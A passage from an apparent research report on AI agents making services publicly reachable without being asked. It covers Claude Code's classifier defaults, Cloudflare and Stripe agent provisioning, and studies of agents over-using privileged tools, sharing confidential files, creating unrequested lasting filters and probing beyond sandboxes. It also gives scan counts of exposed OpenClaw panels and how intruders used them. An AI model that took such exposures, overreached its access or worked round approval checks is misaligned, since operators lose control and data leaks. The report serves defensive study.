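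Codex, a similar agent, relies more on a sandbox, which restricts what a command can access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default. It therefore cannot open a tunnel or contact a hosting company until the user turns network access on or approves a step outside the sandbox. Users can also turn off approval requests or send them to an automatic reviewer, according to OpenAI.

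### The routes to an exposure

The agent could start a web server on the developer's laptop. The server can accept connections only from programs on the same machine, or it can listen on all network interfaces, meaning every network connection the machine has. In a home, listening on all interfaces makes the draft site visible to other devices in the house, while NAT still blocks connections from the internet. If the router has UPnP on, though, the agent could send AddPortMapping like any other local program. On a rented cloud server with a public address, listening on all interfaces can expose the site to the internet as soon as the server starts, unless a firewall blocks the port.

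An agent behind NAT can use a tunnel to put a site online without opening a port on the router. The agent runs a program that connects out to a tunnel company's server, which gives the site a public address.

The agent could also copy the site to a hosting platform, where it stays online after the developer closes the laptop. This can happen without an explicit deployment command. Claude Code's classifier blocks production deployments by default, but it allows the agent to push code to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one. Many teams set their hosting platform to publish automatically whenever the main branch changes, so pushing to that branch also deploys the site. The classifier does check the contents of a push, and it blocks changes that would make a deployment expose more.

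If a service is already running in the cloud and only a rule blocks outside access, an agent with the right credential can expose the service by editing that rule. A cloud firewall rule is the closest equivalent to a port mapping, since it opens a port to a range of outside addresses and normally stays until someone removes it. A storage policy can make a folder of files public even if the operator runs no server.

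Creating an account or widening a permission exposes nothing by itself, but either can make a later exposure possible. A new hosting account gives the agent somewhere to publish, and its API token (a secret string that lets a program act on the account) lets the agent use the account again later. An agent could also give another program the right to change the firewall, or start a second agent with approval checks turned off. Claude Code's classifier blocks both actions by default. It also stops the agent from typing into Claude Code's own interface, which Anthropic regards as the agent changing its own permissions.

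The party that authorises each step often does so long before the exposure exists:

| Route | Who authorises it, and when | Default in Claude Code's auto mode | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening on all interfaces | The user or classifier, when the server starts | No specific block listed | The running server |
| Tunnel | The user or classifier, when the tunnel opens | Blocks public tunnels | The tunnel company's logs, if it keeps any |
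| Hosting platform | The account holder, when giving the agent a credential | Blocks production deployments | The deployment, in the hosting account |
| Cloud firewall or storage policy | The cloud administrator, when giving the agent a credential | Blocks changes to shared infrastructure | The changed rule, and an audit log if one is on |
| New account and credential | Varies by provider; sometimes a single earlier sign-in | No specific block listed | The account and the stored credential |
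| Wider permissions | Whoever let the agent change permissions | Blocks grants of cloud and repository permissions | The changed permission |

The classifier may still stop an action that no specific rule blocks, because it also rejects anything that goes beyond the user's request. Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session on the user's machine, and the classifier blocks the agent's attempts to write to that transcript. An operator can therefore learn later that the agent opened a port, though the transcript does not show whether the port is still open.

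### Local and remote MCP servers

Agents often work through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer them tools or data. Anthropic published the MCP standard in November 2024. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes two ways developers run these servers, which differ greatly in who can reach them.

A local MCP server is a program that runs on the user's machine. The agent's software starts it, writes requests to its input and reads replies from its output, so they need no network port. The server can access the same files as the user, but outsiders cannot connect to it.

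Developers commonly put remote MCP servers, which are web services, on hosting platforms such as Vercel, Railway, Fly.io or Render. These platforms give each service a public address and don't require visitors to identify themselves. MCP also doesn't require servers to use OAuth, a common system for granting programs access to accounts. Unless the developer adds a check, a stranger can get a list of the server's tools and use them.

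A tool that outsiders could not reach on a laptop can therefore become available to everyone when it moves to a hosting platform. Nobody has to remove a password for this to happen, because the local version never needed one. The hijacked Chromecasts likewise needed none while only the household could reach them. All four platforms are in the catalogue of Stripe Projects, a service through which agents can set up hosting for themselves.

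### The Cloudflare and Stripe protocol

On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare, which hosts websites and delivers their traffic, announced a protocol it had designed with the payments company Stripe. In Cloudflare's demonstration, an agent that started without a Cloudflare account bought a domain and published a website on it (Cloudflare, 2026).

A person first installs Stripe's command-line program, signs in to Stripe and creates a project. They then ask the agent to build something and deploy it to a new domain. The protocol then has three parts, which Cloudflare calls discovery, authorisation and payment.

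For discovery, the agent requests a machine-readable catalogue of services and chooses from it based on the user's request and preferences. The user does not have to know which companies sell domains or hosting, or choose between them.

For authorisation, Stripe vouches for the identity of the person who signed in. If Cloudflare has no account for that person's email address, it creates one automatically, without showing them a sign-up page, and returns credentials, which Stripe's program stores for the agent to use. If the person already has an account, they have to approve access to it through OAuth. This extra step makes sense because an existing account may contain other websites that the agent could damage. However, people who have never used Cloudflare get the fewest prompts, and they may know least about what it makes public. According to Stripe, a provider's account stays linked until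 the user removes the link, and the user's later projects can use it too.

For payment, Stripe gives Cloudflare a token that Cloudflare can charge, so the agent never handles the card number. If Stripe has no payment method on file, the agent asks the user to add one. By default, the agent can spend up to $100 a month with any one provider.

Cloudflare wrote that a person must accept its terms of service. Stripe's program has an option that accepts a provider's terms without showing a prompt, and another that answers confirmation questions automatically. An example in Stripe's command reference uses the terms option to add an analytics plan with all prompts turned off. Under Stripe's developer terms (Stripe, 2026), a user accepts a provider's terms by deciding to set up its service.

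InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains* lists four steps that still need a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting terms, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge code. It quotes a walkthrough that places the human checks "at the points of legal and financial consequences". None of the four steps specifically requires a person to decide whether the result should be public, though a careful reviewer might notice an exposure when deciding whether to merge code.

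The protocol leaves better records than a UPnP router does. Stripe's program can show the linked providers, the services the agent has created, each service's plan and health, and how much each provider has charged. It also lists the project's services in a file that the team keeps with its code. But the status report doesn't show whether outsiders can reach a service, so an operator would have to check that separately. Providers may also hold audit data, but their agreement with Stripe forbids them to keep it longer than they need it, except where the law requires (Stripe, 2026).

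### What a spending limit covers

The $100 limit addresses Cloudflare's own worry that an agent might "go a bit overboard" and buy dozens of domains. It does not limit what an agent can make public. Stripe's sample status report shows a project with website hosting, a database and access to AI models, all on free or hobby plans. An agent could publish a customer list from such a project without spending anything.

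Stripe applies the limit to each provider separately, so an agent using three providers could spend $300 a month, and the catalogue now has more than 60. The default may also vary, since Kernel, one of the providers, tells customers that it is often $50. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) describes a related gap in a service that gives agents their own balance to spend, where the controls apply to single payments but not to a sequence of them.

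### Later changes and similar products

Stripe has since expanded the scheme, although its command reference still calls Projects a developer preview. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna announced that users can set a spending limit for each provider and that development and production have separate environments. Agents use the development environment by default, and Banna wrote that an agent that goes "off-script" therefore cannot affect the production site. But a development site can also be public, and developers sometimes fill test databases with real customer records.

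Cloudflare made a more significant change on 19 June 2026, when it began to let agents publish without an account. According to its *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026), an agent no longer needs a user to sign up, open a browser or create an API token. If an agent without credentials tries to deploy a program, the deployment tool displays a message with an option for using a temporary account. The agent repeats the command with that option, and the program goes live at a public address.

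In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque say they added the message so that agents would use the option "without a human explicitly telling them to do so". In their example, the user asks for a deployment and tells the agent not to ask questions, so the exposure is not self-provisioned. But an agent that decided to deploy during another task would see the same message.

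The deployment lasts 60 minutes unless someone claims the account. Cloudflare gives the agent a link to pass on, and a person who uses it to sign in and claim the account within that time keeps the account permanently. Otherwise, Cloudflare deletes the account and everything in it. The 60-minute limit is far shorter than the one-week limit in UPnP's second gateway standard. However, the agent can deploy again to a new temporary account after the first expires, and an hour is long enough for a stranger to copy a small database.

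Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)* (2026) gives the other limits, including 1,000 website files and a 100 MB database. The deployment tool must solve a computational puzzle before it gets an account, and Cloudflare restricts how quickly anyone can create accounts. These measures make mass abuse harder, but a 100 MB database can still hold a customer list. Continuing past the tool's notice counts as accepting Cloudflare's terms, even if only the agent has read the notice. Until someone claims the account, it has no named owner, and anyone who obtains the claim link can claim it.

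Willison (2026), in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, tried the feature by having Codex build a small web tool, and the temporary deployment worked as advertised. He pointed out that people can use the feature too.

WorkOS, a company that provides sign-in systems, similarly lets agents anonymously create temporary environments that users can claim later. It describes these environments in its *auth.md*, a page of instructions for agents. Other companies can publish their own auth.md files to let agents register with their services. In WorkOS's version, a service can accept anonymous agents or require proof of the user's identity, and it can be notified when someone withdraws that proof. Cloudflare worked with WorkOS on the launch, but it tells agents in its own *auth.md* not to try this kind of registration with Cloudflare yet and directs them to its existing sign-in methods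 and temporary accounts.

InfoQ reported in its article on the April launch that AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud still required a person to create an account. That requirement does not restrict an agent whose operator already has an account and has given the agent a credential.

### Approving an agent and approving an exposure

An operator gives an agent general approval before knowing what it will do. To approve a specific exposure, the operator has to know which service will become public and who will be able to reach it.

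Stripe's developer terms are an unusually explicit example of general approval. Anyone who lets an agent use Stripe Projects accepts responsibility for its transactions "even if you did not authorize or review the transaction", including those that exceed the agent's authority or result from a hallucination. The only exception is for Stripe's own technical errors. The terms establish who is responsible for an unwanted service and must pay for it, but they are not evidence that the operator wanted the service, so an exposure created under them can still be self-provisioned.

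Cloudflare's demonstration shows how the two kinds of approval can differ. InfoQ quotes a commenter who noticed that the prompt in the video asked for the domain superseal.club, but the agent bought superseal.cc. The user had agreed to buy a domain and publish a site, but not at that address. The mistake was harmless in a demonstration, but the developer Patrick Hughes, also quoted by InfoQ, warned that purchases of domains and subscriptions "do not unwind".

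Claude Code's auto mode comes closer to requiring approval of each exposure, at least for the actions it blocks. A user can lift a block by giving permission in the conversation, but the message has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Anthropic's example is a force push, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code. "You can force-push" is not enough because it doesn't name the branch. Similarly, a user who gave permission to "open a tunnel" would probably also have to say which local service it would expose. The permission covers one action unless the user says it also applies to later ones. The user can also approve an action from a list of recently blocked ones. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

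The classifier is a second model that checks whether the agent's action fits the request. When it allows an action, nobody has asked the operator, so its approval is not the operator's consent. If the action publishes something the operator did not ask to publish, the exposure is self-provisioned even though the classifier reviewed it.

In manual mode, a person is asked to approve a command, but a developer who approves starting a web server may not notice that it will listen on all interfaces. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that people who have to click "approve" repeatedly may pay less attention to what they are approving. Restricting the agent's network access reduces the number of prompts, but these restrictions usually limit where the agent can connect. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. If a hosting company is an expected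 destination, such a rule would let the agent publish a site there without another prompt.

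## Controlled tests of agents that configure infrastructure

Controlled tests provide the closest evidence of how often an agent exposes something nobody asked for when its permission mode and spending limits allow it. Researchers give models ordinary work and check the results for needless access. In some tests, a model writes configuration code and the researchers look for weaknesses in it. In others, an agent works in a simulated workplace and the researchers record what it does.

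### Public access in generated infrastructure code

Companies often set up cloud systems with infrastructure as code, text files that describe the servers, storage and firewall rules they want. A tool such as Terraform reads the files and builds the system. One line can change a firewall rule or storage policy, so a model that only writes these files can still expose the system or its data.

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilhao and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and private networks on Amazon's cloud. Three were large commercial models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and four were smaller open ones. Each model wrote 510 configurations and received security instructions for only some of them. The researchers ran two scanners on every configuration that Terraform accepted as valid. Checkov checks a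 configuration against a long list of policies. Trivy, as they used it, failed any configuration with a problem it rated medium or worse.

When the request did not mention security, Claude Opus 4 passed Trivy 3% of the time, Gemini 5% and GPT-5.4 1%, and none of the three ever passed Checkov. These pass rates are a poor measure of exposure, because breaking a single rule was enough to fail. The most frequently broken rules required storage to send notifications about events (583 failures), data to have a copy in another region (534) and private networks to log their traffic (229). A folder with no copy in another region fails Checkov even if no outsider can reach it.

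In two of the network tasks, models kept omitting restrictions on the network's default firewall rules, even when the instructions were detailed. This is the closest result to an open firewall, but the omission is a weakness that does not necessarily open a port. Vargas and colleagues do not report how many configurations opened a port to the internet, made storage public or granted excess permissions.

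They also did not build any of the systems. A scanner can flag a configuration that nobody will use, or a port that another firewall blocks. It can also miss problems that appear only when the system runs. Some of the most complex configurations were invalid, so the scanners never examined them.

Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 89 requests for scripts in Ansible and Puppet, two tools for configuring servers. They checked the scripts for nine weaknesses, including services that listen on all interfaces and users who have administrator rights by default. Only 7% of each model's scripts were secure. Some of the insecure scripts came with a warning, but 75% of GPT-4o's scripts and 56% of Gemini's had a weakness and no warning.

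The researchers wrote the requests to invite weaknesses, for example by asking for an outdated way of encrypting passwords. In the paper's opening example, a developer tells the model to make a service "accessible from anywhere", so the resulting exposure would not be self-provisioned. The researchers based their requests on 341 flawed scripts from the code-sharing site GitHub, and only 13 of those had a service listening on all interfaces. They do not say how many of the generated scripts had one.

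Both models could often recognise this setting when asked to look for problems. With step-by-step instructions for reviewing a script, GPT-4o found all 13 cases and Gemini found nine. *GenSIaC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern in older models, the most capable of which was the March 2023 version of GPT-4. When asked only to write a script, the models rarely warned of weaknesses. The researchers then told them to report any weaknesses as well, and scored the warnings on a scale where 1 means catching every real case with no false alarms. GPT-4 scored 0.74 for services open to every address and 0.67 for administrator rights by default. When it reviewed finished scripts instead, it scored 0.94 and 0.75.

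Li, Grella and colleagues trained CodeLlama, a small open model, on examples of insecure scripts, which raised its overall score for reviewing scripts from 0.30 to 0.86. But these scores measure whether a model gives a warning, not how often it would choose an open address itself. A warning may also go unread if an agent writes a script and runs it in the same step.

### Using more power than a task needs

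An agent with several tools may choose one that gives it more access than the job requires. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with 544 simulated tasks, each offering three narrow tools and three powerful ones. In one task, the agent must change an employee's manager. A narrow tool updates that employee's record through the usual personnel process, while a powerful one uses master credentials to change every company directory at once. Any of the six tools can do the job, but the narrow ones return a temporary error at first. An agent fails if it uses a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones.

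Six of the 11 models failed more than 30% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed fewer than 10%. Infrastructure tasks, such as managing cloud services, had some of the highest failure rates, at 46% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 14% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Errors made the models much more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in five tasks, in 13 after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 after trying two. An agent that cannot reach its own test server because of a brief network fault might similarly open the firewall to everyone, although the study has no separate figure for that.

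In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated the test on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). They found that the original measure misses many cases. It doesn't count the use of a powerful tool after an agent has tried each narrow tool once, even though every narrow tool would have worked on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5 failed 18% of tasks by the original measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87%. When the researchers ran two Qwen3 models without the artificial errors, the share of tasks in which the models used a powerful tool fell from 70% to 8% for one and from 88% to 6% for the other.

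*FORTIS* (2026) reports substantial overreach of a similar kind when agents choose among packaged skills for email, online shopping and file management.

In a simulation, the researchers decide which tools are excessive. With real cloud permissions, a task may have more than one minimal set of sufficient permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. It found multiple minimal sets, each allowing different operations, for 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, an interface that programs use to reach data in Microsoft's cloud services. The figure for Google was 3%. A test that accepts only one set could therefore count a reasonable choice as an excess permission.

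### Agents in a simulated office

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. Of the 44 tasks, 24 gave the agent an opportunity to do harm, such as sharing a confidential file. After each run, software compared the services' databases with their earlier state, so the score depended on what the agent had changed, not on what it reported. The researchers completed 7,224 runs using six models and four agent frameworks, which are the programs that carry out a model's commands and can restrict them.

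In the OpenClaw framework, when given documentation for the services and a set of working rules, the models completed 39% to 63% of the ordinary tasks and took an unsafe action in 7% to 23% of runs on the risky ones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks but tied for the highest unsafe rate, though with so few tasks its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 40%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest unsafe rate, partly because it refused to work in 39 runs after seeing a notice that authentication was off.

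The file-sharing results come closest to an exposure. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shared an entire folder of client contracts, including non-disclosure agreements and internal audit logs, with outside contacts. It did this in all ten runs in which it used the Gemini CLI framework and had documentation for the services. The recipients were particular people, so the files did not reach the public internet. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake. When asked to lock down sensitive files, it also removed public access to a draft blog post that the owner had deliberately published for comment.

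Some agents made lasting changes that nobody had requested. When asked to do a one-time inbox cleanup, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 filters that would keep sending legitimate messages to the trash. Like a port mapping with no lease, the filters stayed active after the task ended.

The framework made a large difference in one comparison, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the service documentation but not the working rules. The model took unsafe actions in 48% of risky runs on Gemini CLI and 18% on OpenClaw. Li, Choe and colleagues read the code of both frameworks and attributed the gap to their defaults. OpenClaw refuses a command unless it is on a short list or someone has approved it, and approvals expire after 30 minutes. Gemini CLI has a safety checker but allows everything if the checker is off, fails to start or has no policy.

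That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the default within one framework, and the two programs differ in other ways. Claude Code and Codex had unsafe rates within three percentage points of OpenClaw's when the agents had both the documentation and the rules.

An agent can also look safe because its framework leaves it unable to do much. Without the documentation or the rules, GPT-5.4 completed 1% of ordinary tasks on OpenClaw and took no unsafe actions. On Codex, it completed 30% and acted unsafely in 10% of risky runs. All six models sometimes probed parts of the test system beyond the tools they had been given, but none got past the sandbox's restrictions.

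The simulated services copy the real ones closely, but no real client received a leaked contract. GPT-5.4's refusals suggest that signs of an artificial setting can change how a model behaves. The researchers designed the risky tasks to tempt agents into mistakes, so the unsafe rates are not estimates for ordinary office work. They didn't test any people, so we can't tell whether a human office assistant would have done better.

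### What asking for security changed

Most of these studies also tested whether security instructions improved the results:

| Study and model | Measure | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vargas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 | Passed Trivy | 3% | 76% with general advice; 93% with a list of checks |
| Vargas and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Passed Trivy | 5% | 74%; 79% |
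| Vargas and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Passed Trivy | 1% | 36%; 16% |
| Firouzi and colleagues, GPT-4o | Secure scripts | 7% | 17% |
| Firouzi and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Secure scripts | 7% | 8% |
| Parkinson and colleagues, Qwen3.5-397B | Used a powerful tool too early | 38% | 10% |
| *ClawsBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on Gemini CLI | Unsafe actions | 48% | 33% |
| *ClawsBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on OpenClaw | Unsafe actions | 18% | 23% |

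Asking for security usually helped, and specific requests tended to help more than vague ones. Firouzi and colleagues only added the word "secure" to their requests, and GPT-4o's share of secure scripts rose to 17% (the paper also gives 19%). The general advice in the Terraform test told models to encrypt data and block public access. The most detailed version named the individual checks that the scanners would run, so Claude's 93% shows that it can follow a list but doesn't show whether it would think of the items itself. Someone who can write that list is also less likely to need the model's help with security.

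The extra detail in the full list also made GPT-5.4 do worse, because it attempted more elaborate configurations that failed Trivy's checks. The four small models barely improved with any instructions. Feedback from the scanners worked better for some models. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 18% to 61% after it saw the scanners' findings and tried again.

Parkinson and colleagues compared telling agents to use the least powerful tool with labeling each tool by how powerful it was. The labels alone mostly made agents try more narrow tools before using a powerful one anyway. Combining the two worked best for most models. With both, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool too early in only 3% of tasks, but it still used one eventually in 39%. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues found that such training made one small model much safer on a standard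 test of harmful requests, but its use of needlessly powerful tools rose from 50% to 61%.

The working rules in *ClawsBench* included reviewing files before sharing them with outsiders and ignoring instructions hidden in documents. Li, Choe and colleagues wrote these rules after studying failures on nearly the same tasks, so they may help less with new work. The small rise on OpenClaw could be chance, but at least one rule caused an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mistook a genuine legal notice, which told staff not to change some contracts yet, for a hidden instruction and changed all five contracts.

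### Whether agents ask before exposing something

No published test appears to have measured how often agents make a service reachable from the internet when their task does not call for it, or how often they ask first. Individual incidents, such as an agent called ROME opening a tunnel during training, show that unrequested exposure can happen but not how common it is.

The benchmarks include a few examples of agents stopping to ask and of agents going ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised concerns and asked the user how to proceed before replacing a company's name in every document on a drive. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared a folder of client contracts and told the user only afterward.

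These tests cannot show how often such cases occur, because nobody is there to answer the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero on the run in which it asked about the company's name. In the tests by Parkinson and colleagues, the same model usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. Many operators would welcome that, but the benchmark counted the tasks as incomplete. Training agents to score well on such tests could make them less likely to ask.

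Asking matters more as people review less of an agent's work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveys 142 studies of AI-assisted software development and describes six levels of autonomy. At the fourth level above simple autocomplete, a person reviews only the finished result, such as a deployed application, rather than approving each step. A website could already be public by the time that person sees it. The survey lists the lack of shared security benchmarks among the field's open problems.

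A direct test would give agents real tools on an isolated network and jobs they could finish without making anything public, such as building a draft website. Researchers could scan the network from outside, as Moore did with routers, and compare what they could reach with what the user had requested. A simulated user would need to answer the agents' questions, so that asking did not count as failure. A second scan after the job would show which services the agent had left exposed.

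Any rate from such a test would need a date and its setup described. Even the October 2026 tests used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both makers have since released stronger models. Results can also differ for the same model. Yang and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B used powerful tools too early in 56% of tasks, but Parkinson and colleagues measured 13% on the same tasks a few months later. In the second test, the model often called tools that did not exist, which left it fewer chances to choose a powerful one.

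## Exposed agent services and reported incidents

Outside controlled tests, evidence about agents comes from internet scans and incident reports, as it did for UPnP. In 2026, scans found tens of thousands of agent control panels and thousands of MCP servers that anyone could reach. To compare these services with UPnP port mappings, we need to know whether a person, a product's default settings or an agent opened them, but all three cases look the same from outside.

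### Counts of exposed OpenClaw panels

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. People install it on their own computer or a rented server and send it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Steinberger first called it Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and had settled on OpenClaw by 30 January. Its control panel is a web page on port 18789 where the owner can chat with the agent and change its settings.

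OpenClaw became popular in the same week, and the name changes complicated the first counts. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed panels on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched by page title, and its published query covers only the two older names, so it may have missed the newest installations. Most of the panels still prompted visitors for a token.

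João Cruz of the security ratings company Bitsight scanned port 18789 across the whole internet every day from 27 January to 8 February. *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports more than 30,000 different panels over the period. Like Moore's 81 million UPnP addresses, this total accumulated over repeated scans, and people were constantly starting and stopping their agents, so the number online on any one day was probably lower.

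SecurityScorecard, another ratings company, produced several totals for exposed OpenClaw agents within days. Its *Beyond the Hype* gives 40,214 "and climbing". According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, a search by page title had found 24,034. The 40,214 came from a search for the control panel's browser-tab icon, and 23,505 of those had an active control panel. Techzine also gives 28,663, which counts addresses, and several copies of the agent can share one. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported the 28,663 figure on 9 February.

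Three days later, Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, reported more than 135,000 exposed agents. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* attributes the growth to the number of people adopting the agent. Adoption must be part of the reason, but some of the rise could have come from scanning more of the internet, or from keeping panels on the list after they went offline. The company found its first 40,000 in only 24 hours of scanning and then updated its dashboard every 15 minutes, whereas Cruz had found only about 30,000 in nearly two weeks.

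By late March, published figures disagreed even on whether exposure was rising or falling. During an interview with VentureBeat, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live Censys search that showed almost 500,000 instances, up from 230,000 a week before, according to Claw Times, which reposted the story. But *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), from the security blog CyberDesserts, also used Censys and found 63,070 on 31 March. It concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% since February. CyberDesserts counted only machines that had answered since 30 March on any of four ports, and Maor may have used a broader search.

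The 53% fall is also doubtful. CyberDesserts compared its own Censys search with SecurityScorecard's 135,000, saying the two companies use similar methods. But it also says that different methods can give results that differ 1,000-fold on the same day.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Panels with either of two older page titles |
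| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Different panels over daily scans of one port |
| SiliconANGLE | 9 February | 28,663 | Addresses with a panel |
| SecurityScorecard | February | 40,214 | Instances found by the panel's icon |
| Constantinescu | 12 February | Over 135,000 | Instances facing the internet |
| Claw Times | Late March | Almost 500,000 | Results of a live Censys search |
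| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Machines that had answered since 30 March |

How a scanner recognises the agent also affects where the agent seems to be popular. Censys found at least 30% of panels on Alibaba's cloud. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* searched for machines that announced the agent over mDNS, the local discovery protocol, and found them mainly on DigitalOcean, an American hosting company. OpenClaw's current documentation says the agent turns off these announcements when it runs in a container, so an mDNS search may miss many installations.

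The early counts roughly agree, which suggests that a few tens of thousands of panels were exposed to the internet at the start of February. The later counts vary too much to show a trend.

### Whether OpenClaw was open by default

Techzine and SiliconANGLE, citing SecurityScorecard's research, reported that OpenClaw listened on all network interfaces by default. If that were right, many people could have exposed their agent without choosing to. Censys, however, described OpenClaw's panel as accepting connections only from the machine it runs on by default.

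The project's documentation matches Censys's description of an ordinary installation. OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* gives local-only listening as the default. (OpenClaw's "gateway" is the program behind the control panel, not a router.) It also says that the panel requires authentication by default and that the setup program generates a token. An earlier change to OpenClaw's *docs* also gives local-only listening as the default and warns against putting the panel on the public internet. Censys described the local-only default at the end of January, so it was in place before the February headlines.

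The default is different in Docker, which runs a program inside a container, an environment with its own internal network. A panel that listens only locally inside a container is normally unreachable even from the computer that hosts it. The setup script therefore makes the panel listen on all interfaces, according to OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* and an older OpenClaw Docker guide. For the panel to be exposed, the host also has to pass the port on to the container, and any firewall has to allow the connection. On a rented server with a public address and no firewall, the setting could be enough to expose the panel. The Docker setting may also be why SecurityScorecard described listening on all interfaces as the default.

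Hosting companies add defaults of their own. E2B rents out sandboxes for agents, and its quick-start instructions, *OpenClaw gateway*, turn on settings labeled in the code as "insecure control UI flags". The token check stays on, but if the user hasn't set a token, the code uses a sample token printed in the instructions. Someone who copied the code unchanged would have a panel whose password anyone could look up.

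Cruz thinks most of the exposures came from choices people made during setup. The setup program asks where the panel should listen, and people who wanted to reach their agent from anywhere chose all interfaces. They were often using a rented server because online influencers had recommended one. The panel then didn't work in their browsers over an unencrypted connection, and one way around this was to turn off the check that identified the user's device. The panel still required a password or token, but allowed one as short as a single letter.

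The other common workaround was a reverse proxy, a program that receives visitors' connections and passes them to the panel. Because the proxy ran on the same machine, OpenClaw treated every visitor as a local user, which could leave the panel with no authentication. As with UPnP, the software trusted a connection because of where it appeared to come from.

Versions released before the final name change could also run without authentication, even with no proxy. The first release called OpenClaw removed that option, but Cruz saw people still installing the older Moltbot version, for reasons he could not identify. The option has since returned. According to the current documentation, it is suitable only for local use and the setup program does not offer it.

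*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of agent platforms, repeats the figure of about 500,000 and likewise attributes the exposures to Docker misconfiguration, cloud deployment or the user's choice. These explanations all involve people and defaults, but none of the scans could have detected an agent that changed its own settings, because a scan identifies the panel by its title or icon and doesn't show how the setting came about. Some OpenClaw agents may have exposed their own panels after a user complained of being unable to connect, but there is no evidence of how often, if ever, this happened.

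Many of the panels ran on rented servers, which need no port mapping. About half of the 63,070 machines CyberDesserts found were in the clouds of the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

### What outsiders could do with a panel

An exposed panel can give a stranger all the access its owner has given the agent. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, reports that a researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw panels on 25 January. The researcher could read configuration files containing credentials for connected applications, and also gained full administrator access to the agent's container by giving the agent instructions in the chat window.

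Krebs on Security (2026) describes what is probably the same research, by Jamieson O'Reilly, whose company tests other companies' security. O'Reilly said an intruder could download months of private messages from every connected chat app and alter the messages the owner sees. An open OpenClaw panel gives an intruder direct access to the owner's accounts, whereas an open control interface on a UPnP router gave access to other devices on the network.

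Cruz tried something similar on his own copy. When he asked the agent for its configuration file, the reply did not include the secret key for his account with an AI company. He then asked for the key, and the agent searched the machine until it found it.

Some attacks also worked on panels that only the local machine could reach. Techzine describes a flaw that let a malicious link steal the owner's token and take control of the agent. The attack went through the owner's browser, which could already reach the panel, just as GNUCITIZEN's web page used a browser inside the network to send commands to a router in 2008. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in a version released on 29 January, but most of the copies SecurityScorecard found were older.

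SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 copies of OpenClaw as having flaws that let an outsider run commands on the machine. SiliconANGLE reported that 63% of deployments were exploitable, while a later SecurityScorecard post gives 35.4%. The proportion evidently depended on when the company calculated it and which copies it included. Another 549 exposed copies matched records of earlier breaches at the same addresses, but this doesn't show that OpenClaw caused those breaches.

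Attackers were looking for exposed agent services. Cruz quotes researchers whose decoy on port 18789 received its first probes within minutes, including attempts to bypass authentication and run commands. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks across the internet, recorded 52 searches for OpenClaw and other AI services on a decoy between 10 March and 13 April. On 31 March, CyberDesserts found 9,993 addresses probing port 18789 in data from the monitoring company GreyNoise, which classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs also use that port, so some of the probes may have been aimed at them, and these counts don't show whether anyone broke in. As with UPnP, we don't know what share of the owners of exposed services were harmed.

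### MCP servers on the public internet

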